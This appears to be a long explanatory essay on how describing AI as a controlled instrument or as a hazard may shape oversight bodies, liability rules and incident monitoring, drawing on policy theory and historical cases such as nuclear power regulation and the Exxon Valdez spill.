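# How framing AI as an instrument or as a hazard shapes safety institutions

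## The two framings and the institutions they might shape

Public debate about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) draws on two broad framings. In the instrument framing, AI is something people control, so any harm results from their choices. In the hazard framing, AI is a source of danger that nobody fully controls. Some legal scholars and policy analysts argue that the choice of framing affects the safety institutions a country builds: the bodies that supervise a technology, the rules on who pays for harm, and the arrangements for finding out what goes wrong.

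An invented case shows the difference on a small scale. A pharmacy buys an AI system from a software company and uses it to read prescriptions and measure out doses. One day a patient gets ten times the right amount. A newspaper could report the error in either of two sentences:

- The pharmacy gave a patient ten times the prescribed dose.
- The AI system gave a patient ten times the prescribed dose.

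Both sentences are accurate. They differ only in their subject, and neither mentions the software company. When the subject is the pharmacy, the business seems at fault for failing to check its work, and the obvious remedy is a fine or a rule that a pharmacist must look at every dose. When the subject is the AI system, the machine seems at fault, and a reader may want the government to restrict such systems or test them before anyone can use them.

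Petersen and Almor (2025) tested a similar contrast in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and led to one death. Some students read a version that presented the chatbot as the actor, and others read one that presented it as the company's instrument. The average responsibility students assigned to the AI was nearly the same in both versions (49.9 and 49.1 on a scale of 1 to 100). Using a statistical model suited to such unevenly spread ratings, Petersen and Almor did find effects, including that students held the company less responsible when the AI was the actor. Yet the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version, so the result depends heavily on the choice of model.

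### What framing means

According to Entman's widely used definition in *Framing* (1993), to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular understanding of it. Entman wrote that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was American news coverage during the Cold War, which picked out certain foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression and commended US support for the other side.

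A frame does not have to perform all four functions, and one sentence can perform several. The newspaper's sentence about the pharmacy states only a problem and a cause. Readers supply the judgement (someone should have checked) and the remedy (make them check) from their existing ideas about how pharmacies should behave. The political scientist Deborah Stone uses the term "causal story" for an account of harm that assigns responsibility in this way.

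Entman argued that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because people respond differently when they have little information about the alternatives. In the pharmacy case, the frame leaves out the company that wrote the software. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Readers bring their own beliefs, and someone with firm views on civil liberties may reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster presents it purely as a public health measure.

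That caution matters for claims about institutions, because a framing can go with an institution without having caused it. Fausey and Boroditsky's *How much for a transitive?* looked at trials held at London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. Cases with the phrase "broke it" in the record ended in a guilty verdict 76% of the time, against 70% for cases with "it broke". The wording may have swayed the court, or people may have said "broke it" more often when the defendant really had, and Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledged that the records could not settle which. So they ran an experiment in which 236 students read about the same restaurant fire in one of two wordings. Those who read that a diner "toppled the candle" wanted her to pay $935 on average, and those who read that "the candle toppled" wanted $689.

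Nobody can randomly assign countries to describe AI as an instrument or a hazard, so most of the evidence on AI institutions resembles the court records more than the experiment. The evidence is also harder to interpret because framings of AI can be true or false. A legislature may call a system uncontrollable, and set up an agency to watch it, because engineers cannot control it. The technology would then explain both the description and the agency.

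### Four versions of the two framings

The instrument framing has two versions, depending on whose instrument AI is, and the hazard framing has two, depending on whether anyone caused the danger. The pharmacy's error fits all four.

| Version | The error, told this way | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| User's tool | The pharmacy relied on its software without checking the dose. | The pharmacy |
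| Maker's product | The company sold software that misreads prescriptions. | The software company |
| Created hazard | The company released a kind of system that will sometimes misread a dose, however much care anyone takes. | Whoever brought the danger into the world, careful or not |
| Outside hazard | A wave of AI errors has reached the country's pharmacies. | Nobody in particular; the public prepares and shares the cost |

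These four names are working labels and not established terms. Each does pick out a way of talking that turns up in existing work.

In the study *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers described large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, as tools for the user. They were most comfortable with LLMs when a person reviewed the output and made the final decision. One software engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

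We normally hold the operator responsible for simple machines, such as the old cars, refrigerators and guns that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives as examples. Sometimes the manufacturer is responsible instead, when the machine behaves differently from its specification. This exception is hard to apply to AI. A refrigerator that stops cooling has clearly departed from its specification, but it is much less clear what a general-purpose chatbot is specified to do, so its maker and user can each argue that the other is at fault.

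Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that AI systems are "still engineered products embedded in organizational decision chains" and should be treated that way. It criticizes laws and policies that make "AI" the subject of a sentence, because phrases like "AI makes a decision" hide the people who choose the training data, objectives and thresholds and decide where to use the results. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", Brookings would have a statute specify which contractor deploys a face-matching program and which developer trained it.

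The closest source for the two kinds of hazard is the sociologist Anthony Giddens, whose *Risk and Responsibility* (1999) separates external risk from manufactured risk. External risks, such as illness or a bad harvest, strike individuals from outside, but often enough across a population that an insurer can predict them. In Giddens's account, the post-war welfare state treated sickness and unemployment as accidents of fate of this kind and insured everyone against them. Manufactured risk comes from human development, especially science and technology, and there is little past experience from which to calculate it.

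An outside hazard is close to Giddens's external risk. A created hazard is narrower than manufactured risk, because it requires someone identifiable who introduced the danger. The standard example is dynamite, since a blasting firm can take every precaution and still send rock through a neighbour's roof. Many manufactured risks come from too many people for anyone to be identified as the source. Giddens borrowed the phrase "organised irresponsibility" from the sociologist Ulrich Beck for cases in which people clearly created the danger but nobody is held responsible. Such a created hazard becomes, for practical purposes, an outside one.

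People also disagree about which kind of hazard they face. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann used "risk" for a loss we attribute to a decision and "danger" for a loss we attribute to something external, such as nature or God. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* applies this distinction to the dispute over what and who caused the 2011 accident in Japan, where a tsunami struck a plant that people had decided to build on the coast.

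Sometimes it is a mistake to describe a risk as coming from outside the system. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) distinguishes shocks that arrive from outside a system, such as a storm or an earthquake, from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. It illustrates the second kind with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. The engineers had apparently assumed that thousands of people walking at random would never fall into step. But when a gust of wind moved the bridge slightly, everyone on it adjusted their footing at the same moment, which moved the bridge more and made them adjust again. The wind caused the first small movement, but this feedback caused nearly all the swaying that followed. Later tests put the critical number of walkers at 156.

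### Why the split matters

Calling AI an instrument can help or hurt a software company, depending on whose instrument people think it is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that commentators have for years called generative AI "a tool" whose harm depends on the user. If that is right, a pharmacy that uses AI software is liable for a resulting overdose, and the company that wrote the software is not. Brookings also treats AI as something people control, but it does so to draw attention back to developers, and it reaches nearly the opposite result. The word "hazard" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a natural danger such as a storm, for which nobody is liable, or a danger someone created, in which case the creator may have to pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution.

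A study that sorted political speeches into "instrument" and "hazard" and then looked for matching laws would group together people who want opposite things, so it might find no pattern even if framing had a strong effect.

The newest systems are especially hard to describe as a user's tool. An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person directing each one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of AI regulation in the United Kingdom, points out that someone who deploys an agent may not know or intend what it will do, and concludes that it is unclear who, if anyone, would be legally responsible for the consequences. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls this a responsibility gap. A legislature could close the gap by making the developer liable, as for a product or a created hazard. It could also leave the gap open and treat the harm as bad luck, which amounts to the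 outside version.

Vocabulary is also an unreliable guide to which version a writer holds. In research on generative AI in higher education, *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) found that passages presenting AI as a "tool" contained the most phrases in which the AI does something, largely because they tend to list capabilities. Ordinary readers may not take "tool" as a statement about the user either. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) rated an AI described as an "agentic tool" as more of a cause of the harm than its human user (67.6 against 56.9), though their ratings of blame did not differ reliably. The version depends on who, in the account as a whole, has control and has to answer for the result.

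### Control and severity

All four versions are claims about control and don't imply anything about how bad the harm could be. A car with failing brakes is a product that its maker could have built properly, and it can kill a family. A light frost is an outside hazard, but it does little more than damage some tomato plants.

Engineers already assess danger and control separately. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, grades each potential failure on severity, probability of exposure and controllability, which is roughly whether the driver could still avoid the harm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* contrasts this with an older industrial standard, IEC 61508, whose levels reflect only the probability of failure. Controllability in a car is narrower than control over a whole technology, but in both cases a failure can score high on one measure and low on another.

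How severe a harm is and whether anyone can control it are separate questions, though arguments about AI often combine them because "hazard" sounds graver than "instrument". Someone who believes that AI might kill millions of people, but that a handful of companies control every step that would lead there, has reason to want strict rules for those companies. Someone else can regard AI-written spam as a nuisance that nobody will ever stop. So if a parliament sets up a powerful agency after a run of alarming speeches, fear of the scale of the harm may explain the agency better than any view about control.

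### Oversight bodies, liability rules and monitoring

An oversight body, such as a medicines regulator, has authority to set conditions on a technology, inspect it or forbid it. How people describe a technology may influence which body oversees it. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports on work by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, who collected 55 terms that people use for AI and argued that each suggests a response. Maas gives the example of "cyberspace", a word that let the US military present the internet as another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. In Maas's view, this helped justify creating US Cyber Command. Similarly, calling AI a "product" suggests that existing product-safety rules can cover it, and may draw attention away from dangers that arise during development.

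Liability rules decide who pays after something has gone wrong. A rule that the maker of a faulty kettle must compensate the person it scalds is one of them. Three legal terms recur:

- Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care.
- Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm that a defective product causes.
- Strict liability is liability for harm whatever care the person took.

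The categories overlap, since product liability in the United States is largely a form of strict liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, an injured person generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when it was sold, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless.

Monitoring means collecting information about a technology's risks and failures through testing, inspection or incident reports. Airlines and pilots, for example, report near misses so that investigators can spot a fault before it causes a crash. Giddens complained in the 1990s that societies had no institutions for monitoring technological change. His complaint follows from the account of manufactured risk, since nobody can draw up insurance tables for a danger without a history. But monitoring is useful under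 every version. A manufacturer needs reports of defects to recall a product, and a weather service watches for storms that no one caused. The existence of an incident database therefore reveals little about how its founders saw AI. Better clues are who must report, what they must report, and whether anyone can use the reports to make a maker or user pay.

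## How a description could lead to an institution: theories of the policy process

A description of AI leads to a regulator, a liability rule or a reporting duty only if someone adopts it and persuades people with authority to act on it. Political scientists, sociologists and legal scholars have explained different parts of that process. Many of them studied older subjects, such as pesticides, drink-driving and nuclear power, so applying their theories to AI takes some interpretation.

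### Causal stories and blame

Deborah Stone distinguished four kinds of cause in a 1989 article, *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (reprinted 2022). They differ in whether anyone acted deliberately and whether anyone meant the result. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* gives examples of each:

- An accident is nobody's doing, like a hurricane.
- An intentional cause is a person or group that knowingly does harm, like a cigarette company that kept selling after it had evidence that smoking was dangerous.
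- An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with results nobody wanted. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 aimed to close gaps in achievement between American pupils, but schools began teaching to the test and neglecting art, history and music.
- A mechanical cause is something with no will of its own that people have designed, programmed or trained to produce a result. The category also covers officials who apply a rule to the letter instead of using their judgement.

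People argue over which of these applies because the answer affects who has to act. If a flood is an accident, the victims get sympathy and perhaps relief, but if a developer drained the marsh that absorbed the water, they have someone to sue and a planning authority has a reason to restrict building. Attributing a harm to something people control, rather than to fate, therefore assigns blame and authorises someone to fix the problem.

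Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, summarises three cases in which policy changed as blame shifted. Blame for workplace injuries moved from the worker to the employer, blame for environmental damage from nature to human pollution, and blame for road deaths from careless drivers to car manufacturers. Only the environmental case moved from fate to human control. In the other two, people already blamed a human and were arguing about which one. Whether to blame the driver or the car manufacturer is the same dispute as whether AI is the user's tool or the maker's product.

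A new causal story can also change what a victim has to prove. US civil rights policy once required proof that a particular person had intended to discriminate. Cairney notes that the policy changed significantly when statistics became acceptable evidence that a selection process could not have produced its results by chance.

The four versions of the AI framings fit Stone's scheme unevenly. An outside hazard is an accidental cause. Under the user's tool version, a pharmacy that fails to check a dose is an inadvertent cause, and a criminal who uses a chatbot to write threats is an intentional one. Under the maker's product version, the software company is an inadvertent cause if it overlooked a fault and an intentional one if it knew about the fault. The software is a mechanical cause when it does what its makers built it to do.

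A created hazard is the hardest to classify by cause. The company meant to release its system and did not want anyone to get an overdose, but it knew that some people would, so the cause falls somewhere between inadvertent and intentional. Strict liability avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on intent.

The mechanical category also fits AI awkwardly, because a trained system can do things that nobody designed it to do. Its maker can then call the result an accident, while critics reply that the maker chose how to train it. In a similar case in Hawaii in 2018, someone mistakenly sent out a false ballistic missile warning, and officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it.

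Institutions can also be created without blaming anyone. Cairney describes how Americans had once seen poverty as a private misfortune but in the 1960s came to see it as a public problem that government could solve. This gave government a role without requiring that anyone be at fault. An outside-hazard framing of AI should therefore weaken the case for making anyone pay, but it could still support an agency, a relief fund or a warning system.

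### Policy image and venue

Stone's theory leaves open which part of government will respond. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain this with two concepts. A policy image is the way people in public life and government generally understand and value an issue. A venue is a body with authority to decide it, such as a congressional committee or a court. In Baumgartner and Jones (2000), in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, and in Cairney's account of their earlier work, the two interact as follows:

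1. An agency, a few legislators and an industry run a policy area between them. Outsiders stay away because the issue looks technical or the problem seems largely solved. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly.
2. A group that keeps losing under the monopoly promotes a different image of the same issue.
3. The group looks for another venue whose members are more receptive to the new image, a tactic known as venue shopping.
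4. Officials in the new venue start to act on the issue. This damages the old image further, which draws in still more officials.
5. While attention is high, legislators create or reorganise agencies. Those agencies remain after the public has lost interest.

US environmental groups followed this route in the 1960s. They were losing regulatory decisions in one branch of the federal government, so they appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved before. In 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which gave the groups more access to the courts and prepared the way for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Nuclear power is Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case.

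A shift of attention can reverse a decision without changing anyone's values, because people attend to only a few aspects of a question at a time. For example, a legislator may care about both jobs and health throughout, but think of jobs when colleagues discuss tobacco as an industry and of health when they discuss it as a cause of disease.

Baumgartner and Jones describe a second process that needs no reframing. Legislators have little time and prefer to work on issues where something might pass. After a school shooting, many of them may take up gun control because each expects the others to do so, even if nobody's opinion has changed. If a parliament sets up an AI agency soon after a serious incident, the incident may have changed what legislators expected of one another, rather than working through any description of AI.

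Institutions also shape images. The EPA and the Small Business Administration look at issues differently because they have different purposes and must consider different information first. Suppose officials at a new AI safety agency talk constantly about loss of control. They may have inherited that language from the campaign that created the agency, or picked it up afterwards because their job is to look for such dangers. To tell which, a researcher needs to know whether the language came before the agency.

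### Ownership and imaginaries

Some groups have more power than others to shape how the public defines a problem. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield called this power "ownership" in *The Culture of Public Problems*, his 1981 book about drink-driving. According to a later review, *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, Gusfield argued that research and policy centred on the "killer drunk" and traced crashes to the moral failings of individual motorists rather than to social institutions or the physical environment. Someone else might have blamed a lack of night buses or cars that crumpled too easily. Framing AI as the user's tool singles out the individual in much the same way.

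Gusfield also distinguished causal responsibility (who brought a problem about) from political responsibility (who has to deal with it). The two often fall on different people. Nobody causes an earthquake, but a government that fails to send rescuers can lose an election over it. Similarly, an AI company can offer to help manage the dangers of AI while denying that it caused any particular injury. Someone's support for an oversight body is therefore poor evidence that they also support liability.

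Some descriptions belong to a whole country. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society, call these sociotechnical imaginaries. They define them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can help bring about (quoted in the British Society for Literature and Science's 2017 review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity*). The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society adds that imaginaries help explain why some visions of scientific and social order win support over others.

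*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run away and so needed "containment". In South Korea, the dominant idea was "atoms for development". Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions supported very different responses to shocks such as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The American vision resembles a hazard framing, while the Korean one resembles an instrument framing with the nation as the user.

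The comparison is useful because both countries had the same basic technology, but they also differed in wealth, politics and energy needs. The definition also makes causation hard to show, because a vision only counts as an imaginary once institutions have stabilised it, so every imaginary comes with matching institutions. A researcher who wants to show that the vision caused the institutions has to find evidence of the vision from before they existed.

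### Where metaphors enter

Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, covers a longer period than most policy theories. Maas identifies five stages at which a metaphor can affect policy, the first of which comes before there is anything to regulate.

At that stage, metaphors influence what people invent. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison between humans and machines, and the dominant view in Soviet science came to be that computers were "tools to think with" and not "thinking machines". Research moved away from human-like AI towards managing large systems. At the second stage, metaphors affect which scholars study a technology. Comparing software code to legal text, for example, encouraged lawyers to study what code means and does in society.

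The third stage is the regulatory agenda. Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines partly by stressing the horrific injuries these weapons caused, but the same approach worked less well against "killer robots". The fourth is the policymaking process, where a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, suggests a global inspectorate. The fifth is legislation and court cases. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Their opponents compared the software to an art inspector who only takes measurements, a comparison that would make copyright infringement much harder to prove.

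The Soviet case makes it harder to separate a description from the facts, because a metaphor that steers research also helps determine what the technology is like by the time legislators consider it. But most of Maas's evidence is individual historical cases, which cannot show how often a metaphor catches on without changing any law. Maas also cites an experiment on metaphors for crime in which the wording shifted people's preferences, but a majority favored the same policy whichever metaphor was used.

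### What comes with the word "risk"

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski makes the most detailed argument that a single word can bring a set of legal tools with it. Her first example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

One way to describe the crash is as a harm that one person did to another. The car's backup driver appeared to be looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber settled with the victim's family.

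The other account treats the crash as a failure to manage risk. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had done little about the known tendency of people to stop paying attention when an automated system usually works. It had also overridden the braking system that Volvo built into the car. In Volvo's tests, that system would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20. The US National Transportation Safety Board took this view of the crash because it wanted to prevent future deaths.

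Kaminski thinks the second account is in many ways more accurate. It also shifts attention from the operator to the company, so talking about "risk" does not imply that nobody is in control. But she argues that the word influences which methods lawmakers choose. Risk concerns future harm across a whole population, and analysts often calculate it as an event's probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Lawmakers who adopt this view borrow methods from fields such as environmental law, including impact assessments, audits and measures to reduce the danger.

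Risk regulation tends to leave out other responses. It usually assumes that people will use the technology once its problems are fixed, so it rarely considers refusing the technology altogether. It also tends to offer injured people no compensation, and sometimes blocks other ways of getting compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices overrode patients' claims under state law. Kaminski finds that AI laws and proposals also underuse monitoring after release and emergency measures such as mandatory kill switches.

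The word "risk" does not fully determine which tools lawmakers choose. Kaminski points out that US regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors also practise risk regulation, yet they forbid a drug or reactor until its maker shows that it is safe enough. Some of the AI proposals she examined included bans, and none gave companies immunity from lawsuits. She identifies at least four models of risk regulation, some much stricter than others. In her evidence, the vocabulary and the tools often appear together, but lawmakers who already preferred assessments to bans may have chosen the word "risk" because it suited them.

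### Interests, agencies and the technology itself

Framings may do little more than promote positions that people already hold. An AI company that fears lawsuits benefits from calling its system the user's tool. The same company might talk about catastrophic hazards if it expected this to lead to a licensing scheme that smaller rivals could not afford. Every side in a dispute can find a suitable description, so money, votes and organisation may decide the outcome. Baumgartner and Jones discuss an economic model by Sam Peltzman in which an official divides benefits between business and consumers. If either side loses too much, it backs a challenger, and this keeps policy within a narrow band. The model works without reference to how people describe the issue.

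Baumgartner and Jones accept much of this. Shockley (2017) notes that they portray policy entrepreneurs, the people who push for a change in policy, as manipulators of images and venues. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their best-known book, they also wrote that economic interests become powerful by building institutions to support themselves. But they argued that the nuclear, pesticide and tobacco industries lost ground as public understanding changed, officials gained new jurisdictions and opponents found new lines of attack. Interests may explain who promotes a framing, but not why it succeeds in one decade and fails in another.

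Another explanation is that the institution comes first and shapes the description. New agencies cost money and take time to set up, whereas an existing agency can stretch its current powers within months. Its lawyers will describe AI in whatever terms fit those powers, so an agency whose statute covers consumer products will call AI a consumer product. Maas observes that extending existing law by analogy is often easier and cheaper than writing new law, and that people feel more comfortable with a legal framework they know. The draft EU AI Act fits this pattern because it builds on the EU's existing product-safety rules. So does the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which responded to hiring software with guidance on how disability law already applied.

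The simplest rival explanation is that the real properties of AI produce both the description and the institution. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a shorter version of Kaminski's argument published in Lawfare, notes that AI harms tend to affect whole systems, occur on a large scale and be hard to trace to a cause, and that some have not happened yet. Each of these properties makes it difficult to win a lawsuit, so a sensible legislator might choose risk regulation however AI was described. Scholars of technology law have long debated whether technology drives policy in this way, as *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes.

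Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that the institutions governing AI do not fit its properties. If those properties determined the institutions, the two should fit. Current rules sort AI systems into fixed risk categories, as if each system carried a stable amount of danger. In Paz's view, harm often emerges from interactions between systems, companies and users, and companies respond to rules by moving the danger somewhere less visible. Paz would rely much more on continuous monitoring and revision. The paper is theoretical and presents no data, so it shows only that someone can reach a different conclusion about what the same technology requires.

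These explanations can all be partly true. *Whither the Funnel of Causality* describes the political scientist Richard Simeon's image of a "funnel of causality" as a way to organise how different causes of policy interact. For example, a property of the technology might create a problem, an interest group might choose a description of it, and an agency's existing powers might determine the response. The description would then matter only if a different one would have produced a different institution in the same circumstances.

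### Path dependence

Timing matters in all these theories because institutions are easier to create than to remove. According to Cairney, reorganisation in US government generally peaked when polls showed public concern about the same problems. The concern then faded, but the new organisations kept their staff, procedures and priorities. Post-war enthusiasm for pesticides also left behind arrangements that opponents needed ten years to break down.

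Economists describe a similar effect in markets. In the standard example, once most typists had learned the QWERTY keyboard, each new typist had a reason to learn it too. Baumgartner and Jones acknowledge that some economists dispute both the theory and the evidence for such "lock-in". An additional reason political institutions persist is that their rules give some groups a say and exclude others who might want to change them.

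If path dependence is strong, an institution is shaped mainly by the framing that prevailed when officials set it up. A country could have founded its AI agency when most people saw AI as a useful product, and still run it on that assumption after public debate had turned to loss of control. A researcher who compared current speeches with current agencies would then find no connection, even though framing had shaped the agency at the start.

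### What each theory predicts

Most of these theorists did not address oversight, liability and monitoring separately, so many of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | Oversight | Liability | Monitoring | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal stories | A body gains power over whoever the accepted story blames | The blamed party pays; after an "accident", nobody does | Investigators look for who was in control | Blame moves from users to makers, but the rules stay the same |
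| Policy image and venue | New committees or agencies take over after the image changes | Groups that lose elsewhere turn to the courts | Each new venue demands its own information | The image collapses, but the same officials keep control |
| Problem ownership | The group that defines the problem also shapes the body | Rules reflect that group's view of the cause | Reports record only the causes it recognises | Rules follow a definition from a group with little standing |
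| Sociotechnical imaginaries | Countries with different visions build different bodies | Makers face more liability where the state promises containment | The state watches for either danger or slow progress | Countries with opposed visions build the same institutions |
| Metaphors | AI goes to the regulator of whatever people compare it to | Courts extend the law on that thing | "Product" leads to checks on finished systems, not on development | Courts reach the same result whichever comparison they accept |
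| "Risk" as a set of tools | Bodies assess and reduce danger but seldom forbid | Victims gain few new rights to compensation | Audits and assessments cluster before release | Laws about "risk" regularly ban uses and compensate victims |
| Interests come first | Strict rules appear only where supporters outweigh the industry | The better-organised side avoids paying | Reporting stays light where companies are strong | An industry loses after its image changes, though its resources have not |
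| Existing agencies | The agency with the nearest powers takes on AI | Courts stretch existing doctrines | Officials add AI to current reporting systems | Legislators bypass a capable agency to create one that fits a new framing |
| Real properties of AI | Countries with similar AI systems build similar bodies | Liability plays a smaller part where harm is hard to trace | Monitoring grows as systems become less predictable | Countries with the same systems build very different institutions |
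| Path dependence | Early bodies survive changes of framing | Old rules persist after their rationale has gone | Old reporting categories remain in use | Institutions change promptly whenever the framing does |

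## Earlier technologies and disasters: comparative history

With older technologies, we can check whether the description changed before or after the institution was created. Disasters allow a second comparison, between those with no human cause, such as earthquakes, and those that people cause, such as oil spills.

### Natural disasters and industrial accidents

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) came closest to testing whether a human cause makes a difference. It uses natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples of "focusing events", harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Most of these events changed which issues dominated a policy area. Interest groups often tried to bring the issue to a wider audience or to contain it, and the outcome depended partly on which groups already worked on the subject.

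In the lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) explained the attention a disaster receives by five factors: news coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many participants join the discussion, and their attitudes to existing policy. Birkland also compared what witnesses told Congress about earthquakes and hurricanes. Both are outside hazards, so if the source of a danger determined the response, the two should have had similar effects.

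In congressional hearings about a specific earthquake or hurricane, witnesses mostly discussed disaster relief. In hearings about no specific event, hurricane witnesses still discussed relief, but earthquake witnesses discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake losses. Congress had created that programme in 1977 and created nothing similar for wind until 2004.

In Birkland's explanation, seismologists and structural engineers formed a large professional community that kept pressing for a national programme when few voters were interested. Several big earthquakes struck one state, California, which had the expertise to apply what it learned. People dreaded earthquakes more than hurricanes because nobody could predict an earthquake. The remedy for earthquakes was also easier to accept because it relied on engineering, whereas reducing hurricane damage often meant unpopular limits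 on where people could build. This explanation has little to do with who caused the harm.

Experts could also point to a human contribution to a natural disaster, such as the way buildings were designed or built. After the earthquakes of 1906 and 1925, local boosters in California denied that earthquakes were much of a problem. In 1933 an earthquake wrecked schools in Long Beach, and the state passed the Field Act, which required better school buildings. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew exposed shoddy construction and weak enforcement of building codes in Florida. Birkland thought it was the only hurricane that had changed state policy as much as the big earthquakes had.

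The table sets two natural disasters beside the 1989 wreck of the *Exxon Valdez*, an oil tanker that ran aground in Alaska.

| Disaster | New rules or bodies | Who pays | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Fernando earthquake, 1971 | Limits on building across faults, hospital standards, a state Seismic Safety Commission | No new liability | A network of instruments to record strong shaking |
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | A stricter building code in South Florida, with better enforcement | A state catastrophe fund that backs up insurers | Money for a university hurricane centre |
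| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Double hulls for oil tankers | The spiller, up to a limit, and then a fund paid for by a tax on oil | Citizens' councils to watch over tankers and terminals in Alaska |

All three disasters led to new rules and some form of monitoring. They differ mainly in who pays, in the direction Stone's theory of causal stories predicts. Governments spread the cost after a natural disaster, while Congress charged the company responsible for the oil spill and the rest of its industry.

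Birkland lists three explanations of the spill that circulated in its aftermath: an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. The drunken-captain explanation resembles the version of the instrument framing that treats AI as the user's tool. Congress acted on that explanation by tightening checks on mariners' drinking, but it also treated the ship's design as part of the problem by requiring double hulls. Members of Congress had already been arguing about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, so the spill may only have made further delay embarrassing, without changing anyone's view of the cause.

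A human cause does not guarantee a large campaign either. Birkland found a lot of mobilisation after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, some after contaminated hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed four children in 1993, and little after a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, killing 110 people. Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers and ValuJet blamed its contractor.

### Nuclear power

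Americans first learned about nuclear energy from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a hazard framing was available from the start. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984) describes newsreels of test explosions and a best-selling diary about radioactivity. In the same years, people also predicted atomic-powered cars and clothes wired with tiny generators for warmth. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly over nuclear material and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose main job was to make weapons.

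In the 1950s the US government began to promote nuclear power as an instrument of progress. Baumgartner and Jones recall that Americans in 1955 expected electricity "too cheap to meter". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the nuclear industry. J. Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992) describes the agency as a promoter, subsidiser and publicist that was also supposed to be an inspector and enforcer. Only one congressional committee, the 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the agency, and Congress generally passed whatever the committee recommended.

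The liability law of the period did not match the promotional image. A study published by the AEC in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident near a large city could, in the worst case, cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers and utilities were unwilling to go ahead without more protection. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for any one accident at the combined total of $560 million.

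The industry's interests explain the cap on nuclear companies' liability better than either the instrument or the hazard framing does. Legislators promoted nuclear power as a safe tool while writing a law for a hazard too large to insure. If they had believed that companies had reactors fully under control, they would have had little reason to limit liability.

The public argument changed in the late 1960s. Walker describes two assessments of nuclear power that competed for support in that decade. Supporters admitted some risk but thought it small compared with the benefits. Critics thought a single accident might kill tens of thousands of people and radioactive waste would threaten life long afterwards. In March 1971 a newspaper report, *U.S. Agency Under Fire*, described the AEC as under attack from "congressmen to conservationists, housewives to scientists".

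A dispute over emergency cooling in nuclear reactors shows how a technical question reached the public. A reactor's core keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, an emergency system had to flood the core within about a minute, or the fuel could begin to melt. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* reports that engineers had designed this system almost entirely from simplified computer calculations. When the AEC tested small physical models in Idaho in late 1970, escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break. The models were too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the results cast doubt on the computer programs the AEC relied on to show that it would work.

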